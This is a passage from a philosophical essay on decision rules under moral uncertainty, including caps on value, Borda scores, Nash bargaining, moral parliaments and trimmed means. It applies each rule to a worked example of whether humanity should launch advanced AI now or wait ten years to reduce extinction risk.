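Joint capping keeps rare suffering from dominating, because one bad life-year in a billion hardly affects the total. But when good and bad are nearly equal, it is implausibly sensitive to small differences between them. With a cap of 4.4 × 10^14, the large future reaches 95% of its maximum value if the good exceeds the bad by about one eight-billionth of all life-years. If the bad exceeds the good by the same margin, and there is a floor as far below zero as the cap is above it, the future is almost as bad as it can be. MacAskill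 and Moorhouse call this "scale tipping". They add that if there is no floor, or only a very low one, views of this kind may favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

### Refusing a slightly riskier improvement

Beckstead and Thomas argue that some drawback is unavoidable. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Each swap seems like an improvement, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

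Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness**: any guaranteed benefit, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- **Timidity**: at some point, no increase in the size of a benefit can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

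Maximizing expected value is reckless under an uncapped view and timid under a capped one. Suppose the devil offers humanity the same kind of deal, and *K* is 4.4 × 10^14. Under the capped view, a guaranteed future of 10^16 life-years is already worth *K* to within about one part in seven billion. The next swap offers 10^17 life-years with probability 0.999, which is worth 0.999 × *K*, so humanity should refuse. It should also refuse 10^25 life-years, or any larger number, at the same probability. Under the total view, humanity should accept the swap, because its expected value is 0.999 × 10^17, or 9.99 × 10^16, life-years, which is more than the guaranteed 10^16.

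Because refusing may seem sensible when so much is guaranteed, Beckstead and Thomas also consider a benefit that is unlikely from the start, a mechanism with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version works in the same circumstances, and when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. Each further version saves ten times as many lives in the good case and one fewer in the bad case. After 1,000 improvements, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who would keep the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has to say that at least one of the steps was not an improvement, even though each step saved ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where the mechanism works.

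Recklessness is hard to accept too. It allows a gamble to be better than any of its possible outcomes, so a person who had just received any of the prizes would rather exchange it for the gamble. It also makes any chance of an infinite benefit better than any finite guarantee. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as they grow more confident that the research is hopeless.

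The trilemma therefore gives no decisive reason to reject caps. Anyone who rejects them has to accept one of the other two features, and Beckstead and Thomas find all three deeply unattractive.

### A capped view is one more view

Even a satisfactory cap might not change the decision about AI. Baker points out that the capped total view is a rival to the uncapped one, and a person who finds the cap convincing can still be wrong. Suppose someone has 50% credence in the person-affecting view, 49.9% in the capped total view and 0.1% in the uncapped total view. In the large future, the uncapped view contributes 0.001 × 10^23 = 10^20 life-years in favor of waiting. That is about 45 million times the loss to people alive today.

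Credence in the uncapped view would have to fall below one in 45 billion for the cap to make a difference. But in the small future, a 0.1% credence in that view contributes only 7 × 10^10 life-years, about 3% of the loss, so the cap works best where swamping was already mild.

One reply is that every reasonable moral theory must have a cap. Some decision theorists argue that a rational person's utility function must be bounded, and perhaps a moral theory is a claim about which utility function people should adopt. Baker answers that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last, with no upper limit. This makes it hard to justify being certain that unbounded values are irrational, though it doesn't prove that they are rational. The reply works only if we can be almost certain that they are irrational.

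Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular exchange rate. They suppose that each theory and the uncertain person rank gambles by expected utility, and that the person respects any ranking on which all the theories agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. The total therefore has no upper limit if any one of those functions has none. Someone who caps the total will sometimes have to reject a ranking that every theory supports. Beckstead and Thomas note that their result could also be a reason to stop using expected utility for moral uncertainty.

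As with Greaves and Ord's proof, whether the actual future is large enough for the uncapped view to prevail depends on the weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse try several ways of setting them for a person with equal credence in three utilitarian views: one without limits, one with a cap on good and bad, and one with a cap only on good. They compare two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Terrible future |
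|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If all three views are scaled so that the gap between extinction and the best achievable future is the same size, the safer option is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If the views are scaled to have equal variance, the safer option is only slightly better. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the views in pairs, using a kind of value that is the same on both views in each pair. Suffering is equally bad on the uncapped view and the view with a cap only on good, and positive futures are equally good on the two capped views. On this scale, the ambitious option is much better.

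Using the methods they find most plausible, MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that the gap between extinction and the best achievable future is larger on the uncapped view than on either capped view. They object to making the gaps equal because discoveries about the size of the universe would then change the weights. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With equal gaps, that discovery should have cut the uncapped view's influence over choices of a known size by a factor of more than a billion, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find absurd.

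Equal gaps would keep the cap effective in the ten-year example. The whole large future would then be worth only 4.4 × 10^14 on the uncapped view as well, so a 0.1% credence in that view would add almost nothing. But a year of life for someone alive today would have to be worth about 23 billion times less on the uncapped view than on the capped one, even though both views count that person's life in full.

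## Person-affecting views that only rank options, or rank them in circles

The person-affecting view in the ten-year example assigns each option a number, the life-years of people alive now. Many person-affecting views assign no numbers, and Greaves and Ord left these views out of their proof that the total view prevails. If the sum works only for views that assign numbers, it may favor the total view from the start.

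MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) distinguishes cardinal theories, which fix how large one difference in value is relative to another, from ordinal theories, which only put options in order. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an ordinal theory. For Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. A person-affecting view built on duties to the living might likewise put launch dates in order without fixing how much better one is than another. Some person-affecting views don't produce a consistent order.

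### A circle of launch dates

*Comparativism* judges two outcomes by the well-being of the people who exist in both. Suppose three launch dates lead to different people being born later:

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | never born |
| B | never born | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | never born | 3 |

Only Bob exists in both A and B, and he is better off in B, so B beats A. Only Cat exists in both B and C, and she is better off in C, so C beats B. Only Ann exists in both C and A, and she is better off in A, so A beats C. No set of numbers can represent this ranking, because B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. On the total view, the three options are equally good because each totals five units.

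It is still possible to add the two views one pair at a time. Suppose each later date also brings extra people who exist only under that date, so that on the total view B is better than A by *g* units and C is better than B by the same amount. With credence *c* in the total view, A still beats C, and the circle survives, only if

(1 − *c*) × 1 > *c* × 2*g*

At a credence of 1%, the ranking stops being circular once *g* exceeds 49.5, and C then ranks above both other options. Circular rankings therefore do not prevent swamping when the differences within the circle are limited.

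The circle arises because nobody exists under all three dates. In a real choice of launch date, eight billion people exist whichever date is chosen. Their interests usually rank the dates without a circle, so circles are a threat mainly when these people have little at stake. If together they lost more than one unit from each postponement, A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C.

Thornley points out that comparativism, as usually stated, covers only choices between two options, and that its defenders add a further rule for larger choices. One way to remove the circle is to judge all three options at once. Nobody exists under every option, so necessitarianism counts nobody and A, B and C all score zero. Harm-minimization views also produce a tie. They add up how far each person falls short of the best life available to them, and a person who never exists suffers no harm. In A, Bob has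 2 when he could have had 3, and Cat in B and Ann in C also fall short by one unit.

Both methods produce numbers that can go into a sum, but the numbers depend on which options are available. Suppose A also contains Dee, who has a well-being of 0.1 and exists only in A. If A and B are the only options, the person-affecting view favors B by 1 and the total view favors A by 0.1, so choosing A requires a credence in the total view of more than 91%. If C is also available, the person-affecting view is indifferent, and any credence in the total view above zero is enough to choose A, even if nobody wants C.

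### Turning rankings into points

When theories only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues combine them using a method borrowed from voting. An option's *Borda score* on a theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it. They multiply each score by the credence in the theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

The ten-year example can be extended with a third option, waiting thirty years, and a background extinction risk of 0.08% a year that ends with a successful launch. If the launch risk keeps falling at the same pace, humanity's chance of reaching safety is 95.00% with an immediate launch, 95.24% with a launch after ten years and 95.13% with one after thirty. Suppose the person-affecting view ranks earlier launch dates higher, but there is no fact about how much better they are on that view. The table shows the scores for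 someone with 70% credence in that view and 30% in the total view.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Wait thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total view | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Combined | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

Launching now wins, and would do so at any credence in the total view below one third, whatever the size of the future. Adding life-years instead would lower the threshold to about 13% in the small future and one in 11 billion in the large one.

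Now suppose planners list the thirty-year wait as two options, with launches a day apart, and both views treat the two as equally good. On the person-affecting view, launching now scores 3 and waiting ten years scores 1. On the total view, launching now scores −3 and waiting ten years scores 3. The ten-year wait now wins, with a combined score of 1.6 against 1.2 for launching now, although the person's beliefs have not changed. Each copy of the thirty-year wait ranks below the ten-year wait on both views but above launching now on the total view. With 98 copies, any credence above 1% in the total view would be enough to rule out an immediate launch.

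As with variance normalization, MacAskill and colleagues make copies share the original option's weight. An option's score is then the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above it. Splitting the thirty-year wait no longer changes the result, but the original weights still do. In this example, the break-even credence in the total view is half the combined weight of the two earlier dates. Launch dates form a continuum, so someone must decide how much of it "about thirty years" covers. If it covers 98%, the threshold is back to 1%.

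The argument for using points is that second choices then count. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. Convicting him is best on the theory she finds most probable, at 35%, but worst on the two theories that share the rest of her credence. A retrial is best or second best on all three. The Borda rule selects the retrial, while following the most probable theory would mean convicting someone she believes to be innocent.

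The total view gives each option a numerical value as well as a rank, and using only the ranks would discard useful information. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest scaling an ordinal theory's points so that they have the same variance as a numerical theory's values. In the three-date example, with the large future and equal weights, this leaves the threshold at about a third.

They considered combining the numerical theories with each other first, and then ranking the result against the ordinal theories. Their objection applies to launch dates, where losing confidence in a view that favors an early launch can bring the launch forward. Suppose someone has 4/9 credence in an ordinal view that ranks the earliest of three dates first and the latest last, 2/9 in a numerical person-affecting view that values the dates at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a version of the total view that values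 them at 0, 10 and 20. Combined, the two numerical views favor the latest date, and their 5/9 credence outweighs the ordinal view. But if this person becomes certain that the numerical person-affecting view is false, the ordinal view has 4/7 of the credence and the total view 3/7, so the earliest date wins.

### Outcomes that cannot be compared

Thornley attributes to Ralf Bader the view that one population is better than another of the same size if it has more total well-being, but that populations of different sizes are incomparable. Launching now and waiting ten years would almost certainly lead to populations of different sizes, so on this view neither option is better, nor are they equally good.

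A sum with one undefined term is undefined, so someone with 99% credence in the total view and 1% in Bader's view has no expected value to compare, even though the total view alone would easily settle the choice. MacAskill calls this the problem of infectious incomparability. It resembles swamping, except that the improbable view leaves the person with no answer instead of determining the answer.

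Treating incomparable options as tied would make the sum possible again, but the total view would then determine the choice at any credence above zero. Treating them as tied also misrepresents the person-affecting view, because a small improvement to one of two tied options makes it better than the other, while incomparable options may remain incomparable after such an improvement.

A more faithful method lets the missing comparison take a range of values and accepts a combined verdict only if it holds across the whole range. Suppose someone is evenly split between the total view and a view on which the difference between launching and waiting could be anything up to 10^14 life-years in either direction. The total view favors waiting by about 7 × 10^13 life-years in the small future, which is too little to settle the matter, and by 10^23 in the large future, which is more than enough. The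 total view prevails in a large enough future if and only if the range has limits, and it is hard to see where those limits would come from if outcomes are incomparable in principle.

MacAskill and colleagues say that a method that considers only the available options can deal with infectious incomparability in a principled way. This would help someone whose theories fail to rank a pair of options they don't face. It is less clear how it would help when the unranked options are the ones they must choose between.

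### Being allowed not to create people

On the views Thornley calls soft, people alive today are allowed to make sacrifices to create happy lives but never have to. These views plausibly permit both options in the ten-year example.

It is not obvious how to represent a permission as a value in a sum. If both options are permissible because both have the highest possible choiceworthiness, they are tied, and any other theory with something at stake will break the tie. In the small future, someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in a view that counts only people alive now should launch, since the break-even credence in the total view is 3.1%. If they move the 99% to a soft view, which allows but doesn't require sacrifices for future people, the total view breaks the tie and they must wait.

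In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd try to prevent this by giving each option two numbers. These are its *requiring strength*, which is how strongly the reasons for it count toward making it obligatory, and its *justifying strength*, which is how strongly they count toward making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. Under moral uncertainty, they average each number across theories and apply the same test to the averages.

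The main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless a bystander stops it by sacrificing their legs. On a common-sense view, refusing has a requiring strength of 1/2 but a justifying strength of 10, because people have a right to keep their legs. Rescuing has a requiring and justifying strength of 5. On Peter Singer's more demanding view, both strengths are 1/2 for refusing, so the bystander must rescue. For someone evenly split between the views, refusing has an average justifying strength of 5.25, just above rescue's requiring strength of 5, so refusing is allowed. With eight strangers on the track, rescue's requiring strength rises to 8, so the bystander must act.

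The next table applies this method to the ten-year example in the small future, with 1% credence in the total view. Values are in life-years. On the soft view, the happiness of future people justifies waiting but never requires it.

| | Launch now, requiring | Launch now, justifying | Wait, requiring | Wait, justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft view (99%) | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 0 | 7 × 10^13 |
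| Total view (1%) | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^13 |
| Average | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^13 |

Both options pass the test, so both are still permitted. This changes when the credence in the total view exceeds 3.1%, the same threshold as for the view that counts only people alive now. The method removes the artificial penalty for holding a permissive view, but it doesn't stop the value of the far future from swamping the interests of people alive today. In the large future, the average requiring strength of waiting is 10^21 and launching now is ruled out. Launching now would be permissible only if the right of people alive today to put themselves first were about 460 million times as strong as the benefit they would give up.

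Kaczmarek and Lloyd acknowledge that their rule is fanatical and can be too permissive. In the large future, someone might be 99.9% confident that future happiness justifies no sacrifice and 0.1% confident in the soft view. The average justifying strength of waiting is then 10^20, so the wait is allowed despite the harm to the living. They reply to a similar case that, under their rule, such an option is permitted but still much worse than the alternative. This is more reassuring for a person choosing for themselves than for people who would die during a wait that someone else was permitted to choose.

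They also consider minimizing expected wrongdoing, where an option's wrongdoing is how far it falls short of being permissible. This rule would favor waiting at any credence in the total view above zero, since waiting is permissible on both views and launching is wrong on the total view. They reject the rule because it can forbid an option merely for being slightly wrong on one theory, even when the reasons for that option are far stronger on average.

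Christian Tarsney has defended a similar conclusion about charity. He argues that someone who is sure that giving $500 away is at least permissible, and thinks it might be obligatory, should give the money away instead of buying a television. Kaczmarek and Lloyd answer that if morality does leave people free to spend money on themselves, that freedom has weight of its own, and treating the options as tied ignores it. This seems right, because the permission to decline to do the better thing is essential to a permissive view, and a method that turns the slightest doubt into an obligation gives that permission no weight.

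### Asking what a person would want if the theory were true

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces all these difficulties to the practice of taking values directly from moral theories. He would have people ask how much they would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true. The desirability of option A is then

Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (desire for A, supposing theory *i* is true)

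This works for theories without numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, which forbid lying but assign it no value. A person can still suppose that the ban is correct and consider how much they would want to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing. It also works for circular theories, since someone can suppose that comparativism is true, notice that nothing favors A, B or C overall, and want all three equally. Makins allows that a person's own desires might be circular, but giving some credence to a circular theory is no longer enough to make the calculation impossible.

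The desires all belong to one person, so they share a scale. Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint for judging options, and that judgments from different standpoints cannot be compared. Makins replies that people make such comparisons easily, for example when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

Whether this stops swamping depends on the desires. Suppose a person who imagines that the person-affecting view is true wants to launch now with a strength of 1, and on imagining that the total view is true wants to wait with a strength of *s*. Waiting wins if the credence in the total view is greater than

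1 / (1 + *s*)

At *s* = 10 the threshold is about 9%, and at *s* = 100 it is about 1%. If the person's desires grow in proportion to the lives at stake, *s* is about 45 billion in the large future and swamping returns in full. Makins accepts this, and sees nothing objectionable in people with such extreme desires acting on them. He argues that rationality doesn't force anyone to have these desires, because being rational means pursuing one's aims effectively and doesn't require any particular degree of commitment to morality. He concedes that swamping also returns if believing that something is right necessarily gives a person an overriding motive to do it.

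The proposal explains well how someone with limited moral commitment can act consistently, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how committed to be. On the total view, a government official should care about 10^23 future life-years in proportion to their number. Caring less may be rational in Makins's sense, but he allows that it may still deserve moral criticism. A government would also have to decide whose desires to use.

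A person can also escape swamping, however large the future might be, only if their desire to protect it stops growing at some point, even on the supposition that the total view is true. Makins hopes to avoid the disputes about limits on value, but this limit on desire leads to the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, which the total view rejects.

### Does leaving these views out favor the total view?

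Greaves and Ord restrict the views they consider because they have little idea how to handle moral uncertainty in full generality, and they think it worth working out the cases that can be solved. Their result would be biased if the omitted views tended to be harder for the total view to outweigh than the ones on their list.

Views that only rank options are harder for the far future to outweigh, but mostly because of how the method treats them. Take two people who each have 10% credence in the total view and think that a later launch is worse for people alive today. One counts the loss in life-years, and the other holds that only the order of the dates is meaningful. In the three-date example with the large future, the first should wait and the second should launch now. The second gained influence by giving less information about what is at stake. Someone who believes that losing 274 years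 is much worse than losing five weeks already has more than a ranking, and should not ignore that difference to avoid being outweighed.

Incomplete views are a stronger reason to doubt the proof's reach. If someone believes that no amount of future happiness can be compared with a loss to the living, a larger future does not outweigh that view. Assigning numbers to the view to include it in the sum would assume that the two can be compared, which contradicts the view.

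## Decision rules that do not add values across theories

Swamping occurs because expected choiceworthiness adds up values that can differ by a factor of billions. Several other rules either don't add values across theories or discard the most extreme values before adding. Most of these rules need no exchange rate between theories, so someone who thinks no such rate exists can also use them.

### Following the most probable theory

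Under My Favourite Theory, a person acts only on the moral theory in which they have the most credence. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that this makes a person's choices consistent over time without comparing value between theories. If the total view and the person-affecting view are the only candidates, a person follows the total view in the ten-year example only if their credence in it is above 50%. Under the rule, someone with 49% credence in the total view should launch now even if the future could hold 10^25 life-years, because the rule doesn't take into account how much is at stake. Gustafsson has since rejected the rule because his argument about series of choices counts against both it and normalization.

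The result also depends on how the person counts theories. Suppose they have 40% credence in the total view, 30% in presentism and 30% in necessitarianism. They are 60% confident that launching now is better, but under this rule they should wait, because the total view is the most probable single theory. If they counted the two person-affecting views as one theory, they should launch. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it. Each version has only 9%, so this person should act as an egoist.

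Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice where they recommend different things. Presentism and necessitarianism fail this test, because only necessitarianism counts children who will be born next year whatever anyone does. The person in the example should therefore wait.

Gustafsson thinks that anyone who objects to such results must be relying on one of two ideas. They may believe that theories should be grouped differently, in which case they can combine My Favourite Theory with their preferred grouping. Or they may want to choose the option most likely to be right, which is a different rule, called My Favourite Option. That rule favors launching here however finely the views are divided, but it can lead to circular choices. His first answer is little help to someone who feels that presentism and necessitarianism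 belong together but can't say what general principle groups them.

### Bargaining from a fallback point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash gave for bargaining between people. Imagine a negotiator for each theory, and a fallback point that says what each theory gets if the talks fail. For two theories with credences *c*1 and *c*2, the best option A is the one that maximizes

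(*u*1(A) − *d*1)^*c*1 × (*u*2(A) − *d*2)^*c*2

On each theory, *u* is the value of option A and *d* is the value of the fallback. An option is acceptable only if it is at least as good as the fallback on both theories. Lotteries between options are also allowed. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a billion multiplies the product by the same constant for every option, so the best option doesn't change and the rule needs no exchange rate between the theories.

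The formula tends to favor compromises. Suppose one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. If the fallback is worth 0 on both, the formula selects the third option whenever each theory has at least 30% credence.

The ten-year example has no such middle option, and the result depends heavily on the fallback. One candidate is the worst that each view could get from the two options. That is 1,056 years per person on the person-affecting view, from waiting, and a 95% chance of a good future on the total view, from launching now. If a lottery selects waiting with probability *q*, the person-affecting view gains 274 × (1 − *q*) years and the total view gains *q* percentage points. With credence *c* in the total view, the product is

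[274 × (1 − *q*)]^(1 − *c*) × *q*^*c*

This is highest when *q* = *c*. Someone with 10% credence in the total view should therefore hold a lottery with a 10% chance of waiting, however large the future is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the same result for any two options on which two theories disagree, if the fallback is the worst case for each theory.

Another candidate for the fallback is never launching. People alive today would then have 40 years left. Suppose humanity would still have a 95.9% chance of reaching the large future without AI. Waiting ten years improves on this fallback by 1,016 years per person on the person-affecting view, but on the total view it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of reaching the large future. Launching now is worse than the fallback on the total view, so that view's negotiator would refuse any lottery with more than a 10% chance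 of an immediate launch. As a result, there is a 90% chance of waiting even if the credence in the total view is one in a million, and waiting is certain if that credence is above about 2.6%.

The total view prevails here because its negotiator would lose little if the talks failed, while the other negotiator would lose more than a thousand years per person. If humanity's chance without AI were 90% instead of 95.9%, anyone with less than about 51% credence in the total view should launch now. If that chance were 100%, the total view's negotiator would reject both launch dates.

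Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash rule is "not completely immune from fanaticism", though they find it somewhat more resistant than expected choiceworthiness. They show that the rule follows an improbable theory when the choice accounts for a large share of the possible gain over the fallback as measured by that theory, and a small enough share as measured by its rival. They can't say whether real cases meet this condition, because they know of no compelling way to choose the fallback.

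A third fallback, certain extinction, gives results close to those of range and variance normalization. With this fallback, the rule always selects launching now if credence in the total view is below 95%, and always selects waiting if it is above 96%. So if the fallback is each theory's worst available option, adding extinction to the list of options would replace the lottery with an immediate launch for almost everyone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options that are worse on every theory when setting the fallback, and point out that normalization can use the same remedy.

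They have two further objections to the Nash rule. One is that it treats a lottery as equal to a compromise. Many people who are torn between two charities want to split their money, but few would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to the winner. The Nash rule rates these two options equally if each theory values the charities in proportion to the money they receive.

The other objection is that the result depends on which decisions a person considers together. Jenny is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Each choice calls for a coin toss if she considers it separately. But if she considers both at once, she can compromise by letting the two die, which matters greatly under common-sense morality,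 and giving the money to reducing extinction risk, which matters greatly under utilitarianism. Similarly, adding an unrelated decision to the ten-year example could change whether to wait.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the comparison open.

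### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, which stops an unpopular option from winning by luck.

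Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals and 20% in a ban on eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pork pie. Linguine with clams is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But in the parliament, most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly object to the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry.

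The ten-year example has no equivalent of the curry. If the delegates vote on it alone and represent only two views, neither side has anything to offer the other, and the total view needs more than half the seats to win. It might need fewer if other delegates didn't care about the launch date. Suppose the person-affecting view has 45% of the seats, the total view has 35%, and a view concerned only with keeping promises has 20%. The total view's delegates could win the promise-keeping delegates' votes by offering support on another issue, though their opponents could make a better offer.

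Stakes can therefore affect how delegates use their votes, but not how many votes they have, so a theory on which every decision is enormously important gains no extra influence overall. Splitting a theory into several versions doesn't change its overall influence either, because the delegates for those versions can still vote together.

This protection has a drawback. If the parliament handles decisions one at a time, delegates can't concede a minor issue in return for support on a major one, even when every theory would benefit. If it handles all of a person's decisions at once, delegates can make such trades, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide what to put to the vote.

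One reason Bostrom worked out what the person-affecting stance implies is that it might be one caucus in such a parliament. If it is, his launch dates are what that caucus would ask for. The parliament would adopt them only if the caucus had enough seats or could win over enough of the other delegates.

### Dividing a budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her money in proportion to her credence in each theory. In their model, a representative of each theory owns a share of the money and can spend it alone or make a deal with the others.

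Deals matter when the theories work against each other. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favors a fertility charity, and a theory on which creating people is wrong, which favors contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories also give some value to a malaria charity. In the paper's example, giving everything to that charity is worth 3 on each theory and the even split is worth 0, so the representatives agree to give it all the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash bargaining to choose between possible deals, with the proportional split as the fallback if the representatives don't agree.

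When the decision is how to divide a budget, this approach completely prevents swamping. A government with $1 billion to spend on AI and 10% credence in the total view might put $100 million into reducing extinction risk and $900 million into bringing medical benefits sooner to people alive today. The total view's representative controls a tenth of the money whether the future is small or large, and can influence how the rest is spent only through deals that the other representative also prefers.

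A worldwide launch date can't be divided like this. If nine-tenths of developers launched now and one-tenth waited, everyone would face the 5% risk immediately, and the developers who waited would protect nobody. Proportional division works best when using one theory's share doesn't undo what the other theory's share achieves. Here, launching on the person-affecting view's share would end the delay that the other theory favors.

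Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that proportional division does not cover indivisible choices, and they offer two ways to extend their model. One is a lottery in which each theory's representative has a chance of deciding equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw, but in the ten-year example no deal would benefit both. A person with 10% credence in the total view would therefore have a 10% chance of waiting. The other extension is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which here is launching now. The total view would then determine the choice only if it had more than half of the credence.

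One coauthor finds it plausible to randomize in such cases, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". A lottery gives both views a chance of being followed, but afterward everyone lives with the full consequences of one of them.

They also answer the objection about which decisions to consider together. In their view, a person's options are the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both her choices at once, so she should make the deal. This is less clear for a government, which may be able to announce a ten-year delay but not to ensure that its successors keep to it.

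### Discarding extreme values

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) keep the common scale but propose two rules that limit the effect of extreme values. To use the *trimmed mean*, a person chooses a cutoff *k* below 50% and, for each option, ranks the theories by the value they give it. The person removes theories from each end of the ranking, as long as the total credence removed from that end is no more than *k*, then averages the remaining values, weighted by credence. The option with the highest average is chosen. Under the *highest median* rule, the person chooses the option with the highest middle value, also weighted by credence.

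The paper illustrates this with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. There are two theories:

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

If the robot maximizes expected choiceworthiness, it goes right, following a theory to which it assigns 1% credence. If it instead ignores theories below a 10% credence cutoff, it discards deontology for both rooms and goes left.

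In the ten-year example, the same cutoff removes the total view whenever credence in it is 10% or less, because the total view gives both options their highest values. The person should then launch now. Once credence exceeds 10%, the total view stays in the average with its full stakes, and the cutoff does nothing to limit swamping. In the large future, the total view then favors waiting by about 10^22 life-years, billions of times the loss to people alive today. The cutoff therefore raises the break-even credence to 10%, from one in 45 billion in the large future and from 3.1% in the small future.

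Szabo and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Theories can systematically dominate the trimmed mean if and only if their combined credence exceeds *k*. They can dominate expected choiceworthiness with any nonzero credence, however small. Theories with less than half of the credence can't dominate the highest median.

With only two theories, choosing the option with the highest median value gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, except when credence is evenly divided. The median is then the average of the two values, so the total view determines the choice. The coauthors admit that ignoring every other theory once one has more than half of the credence may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way. They think moderate trimming is probably the best compromise, but they don't say what the cutoff should be. In the ten-year example, the cutoff also sets how much credence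 in the total view is enough for it to determine the choice.

### What happens when the stakes change

These rules all use credence to limit a theory's influence, so each ignores some information about stakes. The next table shows how much they ignore when the loss per person from waiting falls from 274 years to a single day. It gives the approximate credence in the total view above which waiting is the better choice, assuming the large future and a one-point cut in extinction risk.

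| Rule | Waiting costs 274 years each | Waiting costs one day each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, common scale | One in 45 billion | One in 4.6 quadrillion |
| My Favourite Theory | 50% | 50% |
| Parliament voting on this choice alone | 50% | 50% |
| Highest median | 50% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% cutoff | 10% | 10% |
| Nash bargaining, extinction as the fallback | 96% | 0.02% |

Under Nash bargaining with the worst-case fallback, the chance of waiting equals the credence in the total view in both columns. With extinction or never launching as the fallback, the chance can rise when people alive today would lose only one day by waiting, because a day is a tiny part of what they would gain over either fallback. For example, if humanity would have a 95.9% chance of a good future without AI, the credence above which waiting is certain falls from about 2.6% to roughly one in five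 million. With both fallbacks, it makes no difference whether the good future contains 10^25 life-years or a billion times as many. The trimmed mean uses the size of the future, but only for theories that remain after the cutoff. At 9% credence in the total view, it would still recommend launching now to avoid losing a single day.

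## Whether deferring to an improbable high-stakes theory is a mistake

Rules that limit the influence of improbable theories can also lead to absurd advice, such as launching now to avoid losing a single day. Another response is to let an improbable theory dominate the decision, on the grounds that its enormous stakes should give it great weight.

### Insuring against being wrong

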